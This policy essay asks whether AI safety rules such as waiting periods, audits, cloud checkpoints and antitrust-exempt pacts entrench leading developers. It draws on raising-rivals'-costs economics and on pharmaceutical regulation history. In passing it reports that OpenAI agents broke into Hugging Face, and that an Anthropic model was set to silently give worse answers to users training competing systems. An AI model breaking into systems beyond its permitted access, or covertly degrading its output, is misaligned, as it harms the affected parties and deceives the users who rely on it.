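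A follower loses its exemption once it catches up with the leader. It then counts as a frontier developer and must wait too, so it cannot use the delay to overtake the leader. It may lose the exemption even earlier if the law identifies frontier companies by their spending, since anyone trying to build a cutting-edge model has to spend billions.

In that case, compute matters more than a lead of a few months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. The same reasoning applied to companies weakens the defenders' case, because a delay shortens a company's lead in time but doesn't reduce its lead in chips.

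Waiting is also easier for a company that has customers. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The company can keep selling its models during a 90-day wait. An entrant that reached the frontier with $1.2 billion in the bank, no revenue and costs of $100 million a month would spend a quarter of its money on three months of slower research.

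A rule that postponed sales would cost the leaders more than one that only restricted internal use, although it would be just as hard on an entrant trying to earn its first revenue. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June, in a passage Willison quoted, that frontier models earn their margins in the few months before competitors catch up. Every week of delay cuts into that period. Investors do not seem to have found Anthropic's November measures expensive. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them, though prices move for many reasons.

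A leading AI developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and Anthropic has shown that it will accept little of that. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train models unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The Next Web reported that its chief science officer said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from its rivals. He calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to 84 days. His concern is catastrophe, but so short a delay would do just as little for competition, since it is less than a quarter of a one-year lead. The leading developers will probably accept a restraint strong enough to matter only if it also binds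 their peers, and then it will do little to change the order among them.

### An interested party as designer

Karpf, who studies political communication, grants that Amodei believes what he writes. He objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its existing testing and auditing practices compulsory for the whole industry. He also argues that Anthropic will revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He thinks letting an industry shape its own regulation is a mistake even when its leaders mean well.

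He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, they are not independent. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

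Amodei's November essay answers part of this by asking for compulsory tests, run by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to block both releases and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability. These proposals go far beyond self-regulation, but they do not settle who pays the evaluators, and a legal mandate alone would not stop evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they inspect.

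Kahn replies that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that large chains find compliance easier. The comparison helps Amodei less than it seems to, because opening a restaurant does not cost billions of dollars. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It is somewhat concentrated, but he says regulation is not the main reason.

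Some people who do not sell models also support the waiting period. Lifland thinks it is promising and wants it to be longer than Amodei proposed, but his aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he does not claim that it would help challengers. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days that Anthropic now waits, so the law would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals. Anthropic would also no longer have to fear that a rival might use those weeks to overtake it.

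## Whether a concentrated industry is easier to oversee

Checking that developers obey a waiting period or a cap on research compute is easier when there are few of them. But a regulator with only five companies to watch may find each of them too powerful to control.

### What a regulator gains from having few firms

Sastry and colleagues were writing mainly about chips when they listed a concentrated supply chain among the properties that make compute governable. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The proposed international chip registry relies on this barrier. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and few advanced chips could go unrecorded because a secret factory would be extremely hard to build.

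Compute governance does not require there to be few AI developers. Even if TSMC supplied a thousand of them, a registry could record where the chips went, though inspectors would have more places to visit.

Having few developers does help in other ways. An agency with 200 inspectors could assign 40 to each of five companies but only four to each of fifty. There would also be fewer companies that could have an accident. If, for illustration, each developer had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. But the expected harm would be the same in both cases if each of the five had ten times as many users and an accident there did ten times the damage.

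A few companies can also talk to each other more easily than many can. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Governments can also act quickly. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Within weeks, after informal negotiations, officials lifted those restrictions and the ones on OpenAI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Regulating an industry of fifty firms this way would be hard, and it may also disadvantage newcomers unknown to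 the White House.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Most AI development takes place on rented chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A regulator could therefore enlist these companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sets out four jobs for them: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules.

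When a customer asks for a large amount of compute, the cloud company would establish who the customer is, as a bank does before opening an account. It would then track the customer's usage, which it already does because it bills by the chip-hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 14 million hours on H100 chips, so a customer that has bought 5 million hours cannot have completed one with that company. The company can also tell roughly what the chips are doing without reading the customer's files, since chips that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips that train a model mostly read data stored nearby.

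If a training run crossed the threshold, the compute provider would report it. If the developer then broke a rule, the regulator could have the developer's access to compute cut off, much as authorities shut down illegal online drug markets through the firms that host them. Developers might also have to submit audit results before getting access.

A developer could try to hide how much compute it uses by splitting its purchases. If two clouds each sold it 8 million hours, neither sale would be large enough to report, so a regulator would need records from both. A collection of such records would attract spies, and Sastry and colleagues warn that even an employee who moved from the regulator to a developer could bring valuable knowledge about competitors.

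The companies doing the checking compete with many of the customers they would check, which is a problem for competition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes how Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic while developing their own models. As of 2025, Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its intellectual property, and had set up a division to build competing products. Smaller cloud providers were not clearly independent either. CoreWeave's financial documents showed that almost all its business came from large technology companies such as Microsoft.

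A cloud company already knows how much compute a rival rents from it. Under a checkpoint rule, it might also learn what the rival wants the compute for, who owns the rival, and how the rival's models did in safety audits. The company could then delay the rival by taking an extra month to review its paperwork, and this would be hard to distinguish from caution.

Sastry and colleagues expect the opposite error, that cloud companies will grant access too freely because they profit from every sale. They would therefore prefer regulators to make the decisions and cloud companies only to carry them out. The same company could make both errors, for example by being lenient towards a large customer in which it owns shares and strict towards a start-up that threatens one of its products. Leaving the decisions to a regulator would deal with most of this, though the cloud company would still see the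 information.

Oversight through cloud providers also covers only developers who rent computing power. Google and Meta train mainly on their own chips. If the rule applied only to cloud customers, Google would report on Anthropic's training, but no one would report on Google's own. The 2023 executive order partly avoided this problem by requiring developers and the owners of large clusters to report for themselves.

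It is uncertain how much cloud companies would abuse an oversight role, since the role is still mostly a proposal. The sums Anthropic pays for rented data centres suggest that they have a strong motive to keep their biggest customers. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political or ideological ends. The danger is greater for start-ups that bring in little revenue, which is one reason some people want cloud companies to be legally required to serve any customer.

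### How many firms, and how strong each one is

A regulator has less work when there are fewer firms to oversee, but its ability to make a firm obey depends on that firm's power. If concentration makes each firm more powerful, an agency could monitor five companies thoroughly and still be unable to make any of them comply.

At Anthropic's August rate of revenue, a $100 million fine would have equaled about half a day's sales, while the same fine would destroy most start-ups. A penalty that rises with revenue would correct this, but large firms can also hire more lawyers and pay engineers more than the agency that supervises them can.

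The harder problem is that customers cannot do without a large supplier. If a regulator suspends one of five equal firms, each of the other four must serve 25% more customers. With twenty firms, each of the others would need to grow by only about 5%. When chips are scarce, the remaining four firms may be unable to grow by 25%, and the regulator will hesitate to suspend any of them. The American restrictions of June show that a government can still act against a leading developer, but officials withheld only the newest models, and only for a few weeks.

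In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the effects of concentration extend beyond the market. Concentrated production leaves critical infrastructure exposed if one company or location fails. It also gives a few companies unusual influence over what people read and hear, on top of the political influence that wealth brings. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the advice to wait until the technology settles down, because companies will use the time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, a kind of access that few owners of ten-person firms have.

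Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to the companies' power over other researchers. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which its model could silently give worse answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski criticises the company for thinking the decision was its to make, and he fears a "permissioned frontier" where scientists need the approval of a few firms to do advanced work. He is helping to organise a research commons with its own large supply of compute, though he accepts that it could not match the budgets of the biggest laboratories.

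The episode can support either side. Konwinski sees it as a private company governing a technology that others depend on. A defender of concentration could answer that critics knew which company to blame and quickly got a result. But the protest worked because users discovered the policy, and a regulator with inspectors inside the company would not have had to rely on users to find it.

Narechania and Sitaraman recommend the law developed for networks and utilities, which can separate a company's businesses or control how it treats its customers. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases brought after the damage, and they do not conclude that governments must break up the industry before regulating it. Governments have long regulated railways and electricity companies that had few competitors or none. For this approach to work, the agency needs enough legal power to supervise firms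 of this size. Ramzanali and Lenhart similarly point out that FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, is backed by laws passed by Congress and by a federal agency. An AI body without that support would have much less authority and would face much richer firms.

Easier oversight is a good reason to watch chip factories closely, but a weak reason to welcome fewer AI developers. Fewer developers take less time to inspect, but a government can oversee a larger number by hiring more inspectors. Reducing the power of a firm that the country's economy depends on is much harder.

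### Whether competition makes AI less safe

Another argument for accepting concentration is that competition makes developers careless, because each one fears that a rival will release first. Amanda Askell and other researchers have called this a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to lose by being careful alone.

Most of the evidence comes from what the companies say and do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow. That is plausible, but the laboratories may also have thought a pause was unnecessary. Anthropic cited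 competition when it dropped its safety pledge in February 2026. This is more direct evidence, though a company has an interest in blaming its rivals.

However, Anthropic delayed its next model in November without any agreement. It held the top score on Epoch AI's index at the time, and a company that is ahead risks less by waiting. This suggests that competitive pressure depends less on the number of competitors than on how close they are. Three developers a month apart may race harder than thirty spread over several years. In that case, going from thirty firms to three would do little for safety. Going from three to one might do more, but an American monopolist would still have Chinese developers behind it.

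Competition can also make mistakes easier to find and survive. The European Union's chief antitrust enforcer said at a September conference that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and discover errors. Hugging Face, for example, could turn to open models after the July break-in. Neither argument addresses the risk that one careless developer among many causes a catastrophe, since others cannot correct an irreversible mistake.

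Compute reporting might slow a race between AI developers without reducing their number. Sastry and colleagues compare AI with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American politicians overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and pressed for more of their own. If rivals could verify how much compute each was using, they would have less reason to assume the worst. The paper adds that more information could sometimes intensify the race, as it might if a developer learned it was only slightly behind.

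### Antitrust law and safety agreements

A few companies can easily agree on safety, but they can just as easily agree to restrict supply, which worries antitrust lawyers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause in AI development resembles an agreement to limit output.

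Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this, since a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages.

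The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | A developer that pauses alone loses ground |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One firm's failed test can still stop another firm's work |
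| Developers sign an agreement to pause | High | Verification and penalties make it effective, and also help to prove that it exists |
| A law orders developers to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in February that the agencies had opened an inquiry into new ones. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026). In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which addresses how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about the risks of frontier models. Google supported the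 bill. However, warning a competitor about an attack is very different from agreeing with it to slow down AI development.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Amodei had earlier written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after he wrote that, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and Lehane then confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety fears are fake. After the engineers' case, they may not need to allege that. They still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and even several weeks of talks about safety do not prove it.

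The government has shown little sympathy for the companies' request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of firms that want both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration called their bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Asking for both is consistent if the companies want the exemption only until Congress passes a safety law. But the exemption would be worth more to them than the law, because it would let them settle the terms of a slowdown among themselves.

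Antitrust specialists mostly want something in between. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of experts, almost none of whom wanted Congress to create a special exemption. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several preferred guidance from the agencies, or business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter could permit shared tests and warnings while leaving the companies liable for anything further.

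A slowdown that binds several companies probably needs legislation. Legislators could set its terms in public and exempt developers that are still catching up. The leading companies would have little reason to do either in a private agreement.

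## How a rule can raise rivals' costs

Even if a legislature set the terms of a slowdown in public, it would hear most from the companies it meant to slow. Economists have long expected companies to benefit from that attention. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out their own regulation and that the rules mainly serve them.

### Why firms ask for rules

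Import quotas protected American oil refiners at a cost to the public of about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited them just as well. Stigler thought the refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

Firms can also use the state to hold back a substitute for their product. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, and at 14,000 pounds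 for trucks serving only one. Open-weight developers fear that AI safety rules could likewise be strictest on the way they distribute their models.

There is some evidence of similar lobbying in AI. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the firms that build on general-purpose models rather than the firms that make them.

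Stigler thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest firms do not always win. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, against 3.8% for the largest. On this view, lobbying could as easily produce an exemption for small AI developers as a barrier against them. Stigler also accepted that some rules burden the industry, and said his theory could explain those too. A theory meant to explain both outcomes is a poor guide to whether a particular compute rule helps the leaders. That depends on what the rule does to costs and prices.

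### The condition for a leader to gain

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain by making its competitors' costs rise. A company that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money until the competitor leaves, and a large company loses it faster than a small one. Raising the competitor's costs is cheaper, and is profitable even if the competitor stays in business. One of their examples is a coal industry wage agreement that cost small mines, which relied on labour, more than large ones, which relied on machines. Another is a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the leader almost nothing.

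Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The leader serves the customers who remain. If D(*p*) is total demand at price *p*, and S(*p*, *a*) is what the fringe supplies when the rule has strictness *a*, the leader sells

*x* = D(*p*) − S(*p*, *a*)

and earns (*p* − AC) × *x*, where AC is its average cost per unit.

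Now make the rule stricter and hold the leader's output *x* where it was. The small firms' costs go up, so they supply less at every price, and the price rises by some amount Δ*p*. The leader's average cost rises too, by ΔAC. Its profit changes by

(Δ*p* − ΔAC) × *x*,

so the leader gains whenever the rule lifts the market price by more than it lifts the leader's own average cost. If the leader then adjusts its output, it can only do better.

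The size of Δ*p* depends on how the small firms and the customers respond. Suppose a $1 rise in price brings out *s* more units from the fringe and drives away *d* units of demand. If the rule adds ΔMC to the cost of each extra unit the fringe makes, the fringe behaves as though the price had changed by only Δ*p* − ΔMC. For the leader's output to stay the same, the change in fringe supply, *s* × (Δ*p* − ΔMC), must equal the change in demand, −*d* × Δ*p*. Rearranging gives

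Δ*p* = ΔMC × *s* / (*s* + *d*).

The price therefore rises by only a fraction of the fringe's extra cost. If *s* and *d* are both 1, that fraction is a half. Suppose the price in such a market is $37, and the leader sells 36 units at an average cost of $19, for a profit of $648. A rule that adds $4 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price to $39. If the rule adds only $1 to the leader's cost per unit, the leader's profit rises to 36 × (39 − 20) = $684. If it adds $3, profit falls to $612, and if it adds $4, the same as for the fringe, profit falls to $576.

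So a rule that costs every firm the same amount per unit hurts the leader. To entrench the leader this way, a rule must be considerably harder on small firms, and those firms must have been holding the price down. When the small firms have only a tiny part of the market, *s* is close to zero and the price barely moves. Open-weight models may be the strongest check on AI prices, since any cloud company can run them. A rule that removed these models from the market could raise the leaders' prices a good deal.

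*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) adds that small firms already in the market can also gain if new firms cannot enter and the price rises far enough. It suggests that "collusive" may then describe the conduct better than "predatory". Customers lose, and so do firms that wanted to enter the market later.

### A duty that costs every developer the same

The formula concerns the cost of one more unit, which most of the duties now in force or under discussion do not change. According to KPMG (2026), Illinois now requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. The audit costs about the same whether a developer answers a million requests or a billion. Small developers that survive have no reason to charge more per request, so the price does not change, and the leader is slightly worse off because it pays for its own audit.

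Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that early work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost benefits the leader only by driving small firms out or keeping new ones away. Whether it does so depends on its size relative to the firm's income. The table compares an assumed duty costing $10 million a year with one costing $1.5 million, roughly the highest published estimate discussed below.

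| Developer's yearly revenue | Share taken by a $10 million duty | Share taken by a $1.5 million duty |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.002% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0.3% |
| $50 million | 20% | 3% |

The smaller figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a policy group that wanted strict rules. The report estimates the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. It assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, plus outside evaluation, documentation and a quality-management system.

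| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold down this table while the compliance bill rises by only about 70%, the pattern critics of compute governance describe. The percentages are small partly because The Future Society counts the full price of buying the chips and adds €41 million for a year's staff, even for the smallest model. For a start-up that rents chips and employs few people, the bill would be a larger share of a much smaller budget. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's frontier law, puts the cost of a training run at the law's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. If that means $80 million, a compliance bill of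 $1.5 million is about 2% of the run's cost, nearly thirty times The Future Society's percentage.

A run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8 million, assuming that cost scales with compute, and compliance would equal about 13% of that cost. David Sacks attacked a proposed cutoff at that level on 30 November, saying it was about a hundred times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He has a point on these figures, but the share falls to about 2% once The Future Society's figure for staff costs is added back.

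Estimates of compliance costs are also shaky. The US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule for frontier developers would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. At the $100 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, that is about $33,000 per company. Trade groups told the department that its estimate was far too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He also cites a federal review that found officials often had no objective method for making such estimates.

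Testing costs more than paperwork. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Future Society allowed about the same amount for the whole outside evaluation of a model at 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI supplied METR's credits free, and they cost OpenAI less to provide than they would cost anyone else to buy. A start-up facing a similar investigation might have to buy credits at list price, possibly from OpenAI.

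*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites higher estimates of what the EU AI Act could cost, one of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and another of up to €400,000. Both concern individual AI systems rather than the training of frontier models, so they are relevant to arguments about ordinary software companies.

### Who decides not to enter

A firm enters a market if the profit it expects exceeds its capital cost plus its compliance cost:

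expected profit > K + F.

A compliance cost F therefore deters only firms whose expected profit lies between K and K + F. Firms expecting less would have stayed out anyway, and firms expecting more still enter. If the projects worth pursuing before the rule have expected profits spread evenly from K to 2K, the rule stops a fraction F/K of them.

That fraction falls as training costs rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $41 million, and cites a prediction of about $1 billion for the frontier models of 2024 and $10 billion for the next generation. A $10 million duty would have stopped 24% of projects at GPT-4's cost, but would stop 1% at $1 billion and 0.1% at $10 billion.

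Compliance costs matter most to firms just below the frontier, which are large enough for the rule to cover but spend tens of millions rather than billions. Their margins are also likely to be thin, because free open-weight models compete with them directly. These may be the firms that would have reached the frontier a few years later, so a rule that removes them could reduce entry at the top long after the leaders have absorbed the cost of complying.

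Permission to train or sell is a different matter, since the regulator may refuse it. If a developer has a one in ten chance of refusal and would then earn nothing, it needs

0.9 × expected profit > K + F.

With K at $1 billion and F at $10 million, the profit a developer must expect rises from $1 billion to $1.12 billion. That stops about 12% of the projects, compared with 1% for the duty alone. The share barely falls as models get more expensive, and is still about 11% with K at $10 billion. This supports Jeremy Howard's worry about needing a board's permission more than the worry about paperwork, at least if the board is more suspicious of unknown applicants than of OpenAI or Google.

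The example is exaggerated because it treats refusal as final. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that developers cannot recover what they spend on compliance if the regulator rejects the model. But they could often fix the fault and apply again, losing mostly time.

### What waiting costs

An entrant with no revenue that spends $50 million a month will spend $150 million while it waits three months for approval. That is fifteen times the assumed duty and a hundred times the published estimate. Some of that money is still useful, because the staff and rented chips can start on the next model. But investors have to supply the money before they know whether anyone will buy the first one.

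An incumbent with $65 billion a year in revenue takes in about $16 billion over the same three months from the models it already sells. If the new model would have added 5% to its revenue, the delay costs it roughly $800 million, more than five times what it costs the entrant. Amodei can truthfully say that delay costs the leaders more in dollars. But the incumbent can cover that cost from current sales, and its customers are less likely to leave while the rule also delays the newcomer they might have switched to.

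A review also shortens the time a frontier model has to earn its margins, which Dean Ball puts at a few months. The incumbent loses that time too, but the entrant may have only one chance to win customers.

Stigler thought delay was a serious cost of regulation for the protected industry too. He cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines, where a federal commission reviewed prices, cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of administrative costs, including delay. AI developers could avoid much of the loss from delay if the regulator ran its tests while they were still running their own. The 30-day period before release that Demis Hassabis proposed would cost the same entrant at most $50 million. A review with no deadline is worse for a start-up than one with a fixed length equal to its average, because the start-up has to keep enough cash for the longest review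 it might face.

### When a rule helps newcomers

A rule can also raise an entrant's expected profit, most obviously by providing for its model to be certified. Customers trust a well-known company partly because it has something to lose, whereas an unknown developer has to persuade each customer separately. If 200 businesses would each spend $50,000 testing the entrant's model before buying, a single credible certificate could save them a total of $10 million, as much as the assumed duty. The incumbent gains less from the certificate because customers already partly trust it. This depends on customers believing the certifier, and a certificate that the leaders got years before anyone else would favor them over entrants.

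Rules can also stop leading firms from raising their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman wrote mainly about what firms themselves do, such as Standard Oil allegedly charging competitors more to use its pipelines. A court held the telephone company AT&T liable for denying long-distance competitors equal access to its local network. A law that made cloud companies serve rival developers on equal terms could lower entrants' costs, even if it added some paperwork.

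A rule that binds only large firms may help small ones in a less obvious way, which Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model formally in *Safety vs. Performance*. In their model, each of two companies has a set of training examples and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. These answers sometimes conflict. The incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely, so it gives up some performance. Beyond a certain point, more data cannot make up for that loss. An entrant under a looser standard can therefore outperform the incumbent with a limited amount of data, even if the incumbent has unlimited data.

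The advantage depends on the gap between the two standards. With settings meant to resemble language models, halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly eight, or by about fifteen when the standards are already close. The model uses simple linear regression and counts data, not compute, so it can't be used to work out how large a real exemption should be. It also assumes that safety makes an AI system less useful. If customers will pay for a safer system, the stricter standard may be worth having. Where the assumption holds, the entrant wins by being less safe, which is at odds with the purpose of a safety law.

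Exemptions by size follow the same logic, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests using staff numbers or revenue to protect start-ups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from European privacy law, which raised production costs by well under 1% overall, with small firms bearing most of the increase.

A government can spare small firms the cost of an audit by exempting them or by paying for it. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), subsidies increase spending on safety, while too strict an audit can push the AI developer out of the market. Ten audits at $1.5 million each would cost a government $15 million, less than a day's revenue for Anthropic.

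### What to measure

Comparing the prices of similar models before and after a rule takes effect would show whether the condition in Salop and Scheffman's model holds. If small developers withdraw and the leaders' prices rise more than their costs per request do, the leaders have gained. If prices keep falling at their usual rate, either the small developers were not holding prices down or something else, such as Chinese models, still is.

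Judging the fixed cost requires data on what firms spent on compliance, relative to their revenue and training budgets, rather than forecasts made before the rule existed. A regulator could easily collect this data from the firms it inspects. It could also publish refusals, the cash each newcomer spent while waiting, and the number of days from application to decision, listed separately for newcomers and established developers.

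Firms that never apply are harder to count. Signs of them would include training runs kept just under a threshold and investors who turned down a developer because of the rule. The test for certificates is whether businesses buy from unknown developers more often after those developers earn one. All these figures need to be compared with figures for firms or places that the rule does not cover.

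## What happened in pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and banking

Economists have made such comparisons in older industries for decades. Drug companies, reactor makers and banks all need government approval before they can do business, and newcomers became scarce in all three industries after approval got harder. Other things changed at about the same time, so most of the research tries to separate their effects from those of the rules.

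### Pharmaceuticals

Under a 1938 law, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and in 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, submit a plan before testing it on people, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The average review time grew from 7 months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967. Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961 and only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

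The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He estimated how the number of new drugs had varied with demand before 1962, projected that relationship forward, and attributed the whole shortfall from the projection to the law. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a report for Congress, he concluded that the law halved the number of new drugs each year, doubled the cost of developing one, and cost patients the equivalent of a $300 million annual tax.

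His method counts every change after 1962 that demand doesn't explain as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed other possible causes. Chemists might already have found the easy drugs. Safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. After thalidomide, doctors might have hesitated to prescribe unfamiliar drugs, and companies might have hesitated to risk their reputations on them, whatever the law required. Martin Baily had tried to separate the law's effect from the exhaustion of easy discoveries using American data alone, but when Grabowski and his co-authors added five more years of data, Baily's measure of exhaustion was no longer statistically significant.

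They used Britain as a control instead. British companies had the same science and the same fear of another thalidomide, but did not have to prove a drug's effectiveness to a regulator until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar of research, scaled so that 1966–70 equals 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
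| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |

Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have followed the British path, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In a regression that allowed for the British trend, the law raised the cost per drug by a factor of about 2.3 (a coefficient of −0.85 on the logarithm of productivity). Other versions of the regression gave factors as low as 1.8.

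Britain is an imperfect control. It began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA. Regulation therefore probably caused some of the British decline too, which would make the American estimate too low. The comparison also rests on only two years of British data from before the law. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Steven Wiggins later put the loss at about 60% of new drugs but found that it began only in the 1970s.

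The decline would matter less if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman concluded from medical experts' ratings that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. But the FDA's review of products approved between 1938 and 1962 eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The FDA's count includes new mixtures of old ingredients, while Peltzman counted only new compounds.

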